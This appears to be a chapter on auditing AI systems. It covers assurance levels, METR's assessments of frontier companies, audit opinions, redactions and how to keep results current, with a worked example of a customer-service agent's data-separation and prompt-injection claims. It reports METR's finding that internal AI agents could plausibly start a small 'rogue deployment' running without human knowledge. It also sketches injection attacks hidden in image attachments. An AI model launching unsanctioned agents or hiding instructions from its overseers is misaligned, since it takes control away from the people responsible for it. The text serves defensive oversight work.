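Before reaching a conclusion, the auditor should let the vendor correct factual errors. The vendor may produce useful new evidence or merely press for softer wording. Keeping each draft makes it possible to tell later which happened. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how they differed.

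### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the company let them examine and how much they had to take on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits of frontier AI companies on this basis. In the table, an auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, one with grey-box access also sees some of its internals, and one with white-box access sees all of them.

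| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, to several model versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks; interviews with key staff | Possible already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box; samples of logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in service | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
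| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; study of models' internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure; several independent audit teams; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, including destroying sample chips to look for tampering; attacks on the verification methods | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

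At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the audit will miss undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit.

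An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can detect negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying, so sophisticated fraud and secret training runs can go undetected.

AAL-3 should expose most concealment, including major training runs that the company didn't disclose. It could still fail if the company corrupted the monitoring or colluded with others. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden training runs. The main remaining risks would be evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in cryptography. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 for arms-control treaties.

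They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The AAL-4 estimate looks low, since it is about the same as the one for AAL-3 but covers several separate teams, constant monitoring and surprise inspections. Even AAL-1 would be too expensive for many small vendors. The vendor of the customer-service agent can still use the idea behind the levels by asking its auditor to list what the auditor took on trust.

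### What auditors have done inside frontier companies

When Brundage and colleagues published the scale, they reported that auditors had already reached AAL-1. No known public source assigns AAL-2 to a later assessment, so whether any has reached that level has to be judged from what the assessors did.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

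The companies couldn't veto this report, but METR let each company withdraw silently before it had approved any of its non-public information for publication. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. Audit reports rarely disclose such things, and these disclosures show why voluntary access puts the evaluator in a weak position.

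METR's autumn work at Anthropic was more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

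Outsiders can check little of an auditor's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore gain a lot from this arrangement only if they trust METR.

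METR had enough access to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This work comes close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covers only one question. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 audits to look at a company's practices more broadly. AAL-3 requires an engagement of several years, which nobody can have completed so soon, and there is no sign of an AAL-4 audit.

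More assessments are under way. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, so their full results can't appear before 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. He also thinks Goodfire, one of the four, is closer to a contractor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

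Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so readers of its findings should ask how much of that business depends on Anthropic. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* explains that his institute, AVERI, also plans pilot audits but doesn't aim to become an auditor.

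None of the published assessments was mainly an audit of information security. METR examined what AI agents might do inside a company and how fast that company's models were improving. A buyer will find little in METR's reports about whether an outsider could steal a developer's model weights or read its users' conversations.

The Frontier Model Forum maintains that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Outside assessments can't replace daily work, since an auditor who visits for eleven weeks a year can't respond to a break-in during the other 41. But the Forum also describes developers as choosing when and how deeply to involve outsiders. A developer with that freedom could keep outsiders away from its weakest areas, where internal teams are most likely to have missed something.

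### Reaching one conclusion

The auditor must then use this evidence to judge each claim. The separation claim has three sub-claims, covering (1) the database, (2) the index and other stored memory, and (3) the model's training data. It fails if any one of them fails, so small doubts about each add up. If each of the three findings has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 14% chance (1 − 0.95^3) that at least one is.

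If the auditor has good evidence for all three, the claim stands. If a tester obtained another shopper's address within the claim's conditions, the claim is false. If the evidence supports only part of the claim, the vendor can narrow it, for example by leaving out the search index, as long as buyers can see the change. Desai warns that a developer may press for a narrower scope because it dislikes a finding, so the auditor should still report any leak already found.

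The hardest case is missing evidence, such as when the vendor refuses to hand over the search logs or has deleted those for July. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, citing the accounting standards ISA 705 and AS 3105. But those standards are milder. An accountant who can't get enough evidence makes an exception for the missing part, or gives no opinion if the gap could affect the whole conclusion. That is usually the better rule for security claims too, because a refusal is suspicious but doesn't prove that data leaked.

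The auditor should give no opinion on the separation claim if the vendor withholds the search logs and no other evidence can replace them. The same applies if staff may speak only with a manager present, or if the managers won't sign the representation letter. An auditor under pressure should not offer limited assurance instead, because the phrase "nothing came to our attention" would mislead readers when the vendor controlled what the auditor could see.

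A vendor that expects the auditor to decline to give an opinion may try to end the audit early and hire another auditor. The contract should let the auditor tell buyers who ask that the audit was started but ended without a conclusion.

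## Reporting the result and keeping it valid

The auditor of the customer-service agent has reached a conclusion on each of the three claims and must now report these conclusions to shops that saw none of the work. The shops need to know what the auditor concluded, how far to trust each conclusion, and which later changes to the agent would make it out of date.

### What the report contains

The scope is the part of the system the auditor examined. Here it includes version 4 of the agent with its database, search index, logs and tools, but not a special version for the vendor's largest shop. The criteria are the vendor's three claims, word for word, and the period runs from 1 March to 31 August. The method describes how the auditor reran the database query, sampled 60 access changes and had two testers attack the agent for 80 hours each. The exceptions are the faults the auditor found, such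 as one approval without a date and two days in July without search logs. Management's response is the vendor's comment on those exceptions, and the opinion is the auditor's conclusion.

The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000) requires the auditor to keep the conclusion clearly separate from recommendations and other comments. If the missing July logs affect the conclusion, the auditor therefore has to mention them there, not only in a later recommendation for better log storage.

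Management's response needs particular care because the vendor wrote it. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls* (2026), a study guide for accountants, warns readers not to treat such a response as an automatic fix. If the vendor writes that it repaired the log storage in September, the claim is unverified unless the auditor tested the repair.

### Four kinds of opinion

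An unqualified opinion means that the claim is correct in all material respects. It can still come with exceptions, as Strike Graph, a compliance company, notes. The approval without a date, for example, wouldn't change the auditor's conclusion. A guide from SANS, a security training organisation, therefore goes too far in saying that an unqualified opinion means the auditor found no issues.

A qualified opinion means the claim is correct except for a stated matter. An adverse opinion means the claim is wrong, and a disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion. When evidence is missing or the claim contains a material error, the auditor gives a qualified opinion unless the problem is "pervasive". If it is pervasive, the auditor gives a disclaimer for missing evidence and an adverse opinion for a material error. Under IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent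 Auditor’s Report*, a problem in company accounts is pervasive if, for instance, it isn't confined to specific items or could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts.

This test suits accounts better than security claims. A company's accounts may be broadly right despite an error in one small item, but a claim that customers' data is kept separate is false if one customer can reach another's data through the search index. The auditor should then give an adverse opinion on that claim, even if every other safeguard worked. In a SOC 2 report, which covers many controls, the same fault might lead only to a qualified opinion.

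PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an American standard for auditing company accounts, calls for a qualified opinion to use words such as "except for" and rejects "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. The exception must also concern what the auditor might have found, not the missing evidence itself. By that rule, a verifier would write "except for any leak that the missing logs would have shown" rather than "except for the missing logs".

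*Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes proposed American rules that would let accountants qualify or disclaim a limited-assurance conclusion when evidence is missing. If the possible errors are material and pervasive, the accountant should withdraw if practicable and disclaim only if not. A disclaimer would serve buyers better, because a withdrawal may leave them without a report.

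An auditor can give the three claims different kinds of opinion. According to ICAEW, one report can contain separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, some with reasonable assurance and others with limited assurance.

### The full report and the public summary

Many readers see only a summary. Schellman lists the usual readers of a SOC 2 report as the vendor's leadership, existing customers, their auditors and some prospective customers, all of whom may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* explains that the public version, SOC 3, omits the detailed list of controls. A shop that reads only the SOC 3 report therefore can't check whether the vendor had any controls for the search index.

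For frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

Some AI companies have wanted more control than this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Their concern is reasonable,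 but a company with approval rights over a whole report can also delay an unfavourable conclusion.

Companies had narrower rights in METR's pilot with four AI companies. METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company and let it approve only which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. METR also told readers that the public report noted every redaction important to its conclusions. In an earlier review, METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance, which at least tells readers that someone independent checked them.

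A redaction does the most damage when it removes a limitation. If the vendor blacked out the statement that the July logs were missing, calling it an infrastructure detail, the separation claim would appear to have passed without exception. The auditor can let the vendor redact server names and the text of attacks, but should not let it redact the scope, the exceptions or the reasons for a qualified opinion.

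### A model conclusion and an overstated one

The auditor's conclusion might read as follows.

> We examined version 4 of the agent, as sold to most online shops, from 1 March to 31 August, and assumed that the cloud company's staff were honest. The annex contains the vendor's three claims in full. In our opinion, the identity claim is correct, and the separation claim is correct except for any leak that the missing search logs for 14 and 15 July would have shown. To test the injection claim, two testers who knew the defences worked for 80 hours each and made 5,000 attempts. None leaked a shopper's data, and nothing else came to our attention to indicate that the claim is wrong. We give only limited assurance on this claim, and an attack that we did not try might succeed. We did not examine physical attacks on the processors, backdoors with unknown triggers, the largest shop's special version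 or any shop's own settings, and we did no work after 20 September. These conclusions do not cover a version with a different model, instructions, filters, tools or permissions.

The vendor's marketing department might turn this into: "Independent auditors have certified that our agent is secure. It had a 0% attack success rate, which proves that hackers can't manipulate it. Your customers' data is fully protected and will remain so."

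| Overstated wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "certified" | The auditor gave opinions and issued no certificate |
| "our agent" | Gives no version, settings or period |
| "is secure" | Names no asset and no attacker |
| "a 0% attack success rate" | Omits the number of attempts; after 5,000 failures, the true rate could still be up to 0.06% |
| "proves that hackers can't manipulate it" | Presents limited assurance as proof |
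| "fully protected" | Drops the July exception and everything the auditor did not examine |
| "will remain so" | The auditor examined only the past |

The audit contract should require the auditor's consent to any public summary of the result.

### Why AI results age quickly

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor has no duty to run further tests after the date of the report. They must respond only if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report had they known it at the time. The conclusion about March to August can therefore stay correct but become less useful over time to a shop that wants to know about the current agent.

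The delay can be long even at a large company. The latest SOC 2 report in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so a buyer who reads it in December 2026 gets no evidence about the last five months. The delay matters more for a model's resistance to attack than for a routine such as reviewing staff access, which may stay the same for years. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

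Results can also go out of date when the vendor changes nothing, because attackers keep learning.

### The three claims over a year

Suppose the auditor signs the report on 20 September. Six weeks later, the vendor replaces the base model with a newer one and fine-tunes it on the same support conversations. In February, the vendor connects a tool that exchanges messages with delivery companies. In May, a researcher publishes a new way to hide instructions in image attachments.

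| Event | Identity claim | Separation claim | Injection claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September: auditor signs the report | Stands for the period | Stands, except for two days in July | Limited assurance |
| 1 November: vendor replaces the base model | False until reviewers examine the new model | Database and index findings stand; retest what the model can recite | Unsupported; repeat the attack tests |
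| February: vendor connects the delivery tool | Stands if the model files are unchanged | Retest what the tool can read and store | Retest the new routes in and out |
| May: researcher publishes the attack | Stands | Stands if access is still limited outside the model | In doubt; try the attack within days |

Replacing the base model weakens the vendor's evidence more than any other change. The old fingerprints no longer match, so the identity claim fails. Taking new ones needs only minutes, but the reviewers also have to examine the new model. The database rule doesn't depend on the model, so the auditor can confirm it by rerunning a query. But the new model may have memorised different customer records during fine-tuning, so the separation claim isn't fully supported until testers have tried to extract them.

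The delivery tool does not change the model files, but it may receive the address of every shopper awaiting a parcel. It also gives an attacker a new place to put hostile text and perhaps a way to send data out. If the vendor has to change the software that remote attestation measures, it also needs to publish a new approved measurement.

After the researcher publishes the new attack, testers should try it on the live agent and on an archived copy of version 4. If the attack makes version 4 leak data, the injection claim was already false when the auditor signed the report, and the auditor should consider correcting the report. The sentence "nothing came to our attention" would still be true, so limited assurance on this claim should never be the vendor's only defence.

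### Ways to keep a result current

The retest cost below assumes two testers working 80 hours each at $150 an hour.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Almost nothing until renewal | The result remains officially valid after any change |
| Periodic retests | $24,000 each, or $96,000 a year if quarterly | Changes between retests go untested |
| Event triggers | Depends on how often the system changes | The vendor may not report a change or may call it minor |
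| Continuous monitoring | Software, and staff to investigate alerts | It may cover only what is easy to measure |
| Automatic withdrawal | Engineering, and sales lost while the result is suspended | Software can't check every assumption |

A 12-month certificate issued on 20 September would have stayed valid through all three later events. With quarterly retests, which AIUC-1 uses, the new base model would have run for seven weeks before testers attacked it. An event trigger would have led to a test before launch, provided the vendor told the auditor about the new model.

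Event triggers require agreement on which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how much an AI system must change before it needs a new review. For the customer-service agent, it is simpler to list the changes that always require one, such as a new model, tool, permission or source of text. The auditor should also periodically review the smaller changes together, since ten minor edits to the agent's instructions can add up to a major change. METR similarly promised to update its second review of Anthropic's sabotage report if later changes to the text materially affected its opinions.

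Continuous monitoring can make an agent seem more secure than it is if it covers only what is easy to measure. A dashboard that records whether the outgoing filter ran would stay green while the new image attack worked. If managers earn bonuses for a green dashboard, they have a reason to improve the measurements instead of the agent's security. Regular attacks would help expose this if the attackers can't see what the software monitors.

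Under automatic withdrawal, a public status page could change from "valid" to "under review" as soon as a model fingerprint stopped matching. Brundage and colleagues recommend such a system but warn auditors against overreacting to changes. A strict rule could make the agent less secure if the vendor delayed an urgent repair to keep the "valid" status. The auditor could allow emergency repairs for a few days, show them on the status page and test them afterwards.

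The three claims need more than one method. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour continuously. The customer-service vendor could use automatic withdrawal for fingerprints and database rules, event triggers for new models and tools, and quarterly attacks to test the injection claim. A 12-month expiry would catch changes that the other methods missed.

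### How a buyer should read the report

SOC 2 reports vary in layout because the AICPA lets companies choose the format of their system descriptions, but a shop can read any vendor's report in the following order.

1. Start with the system description, which SANS recommends reading if you read nothing else. It should name your version, tools and data flows. Doubt a report that says only "the agent" or "the platform". Lists of audited products can also be unclear. In OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a blank can mean either that a product is outside an audit's scope or that the audit doesn't apply to it.
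2. Find the dates of the tests. RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026) advises asking for the date of the evidence, not of the certificate. Doubt a result from before the current model went into service.
3. Read the opinion and compare it with the claim you care about. Doubt an opinion that covers the vendor's policies when you asked about leaked addresses.
4. Check who did the work. Doubt a firm that can't say who attacked the agent, or a report with warning signs like those in the Delve files.
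5. Read the tests and exceptions. Doubt a 0% attack success rate with no number of attempts.
6. Read management's response. Deloitte, the accounting firm, suggests asking whether the auditor tested the repairs. Doubt "we have fixed this" if only the vendor confirms it.
7. Look for the suppliers. A report may include a supplier's controls or leave them out and only describe its services. Doubt a report that leaves out the cloud company if the vendor can't supply a separate report on it.
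8. Find the controls that the vendor expects you to run. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* explains that readers are responsible for checking these. Doubt the result for your own shop if, for example, the vendor assumes that you remove former employees' accounts and you don't.
9. Ask what has changed since the tests. Doubt "nothing material" without a list of changes.

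A doubtful answer doesn't always rule out a purchase. The shop can ask for a new test, limit what the agent can reach, or buy it and record the remaining risk. RockCyber advises naming a person responsible for that risk and deciding in advance what would trigger a new assessment. It also suggests a contract term that requires the vendor to produce fresh evidence on a schedule tied to retraining. The shop should extend that term to new tools and permissions, because adding the delivery tool in February would not have involved retraining.
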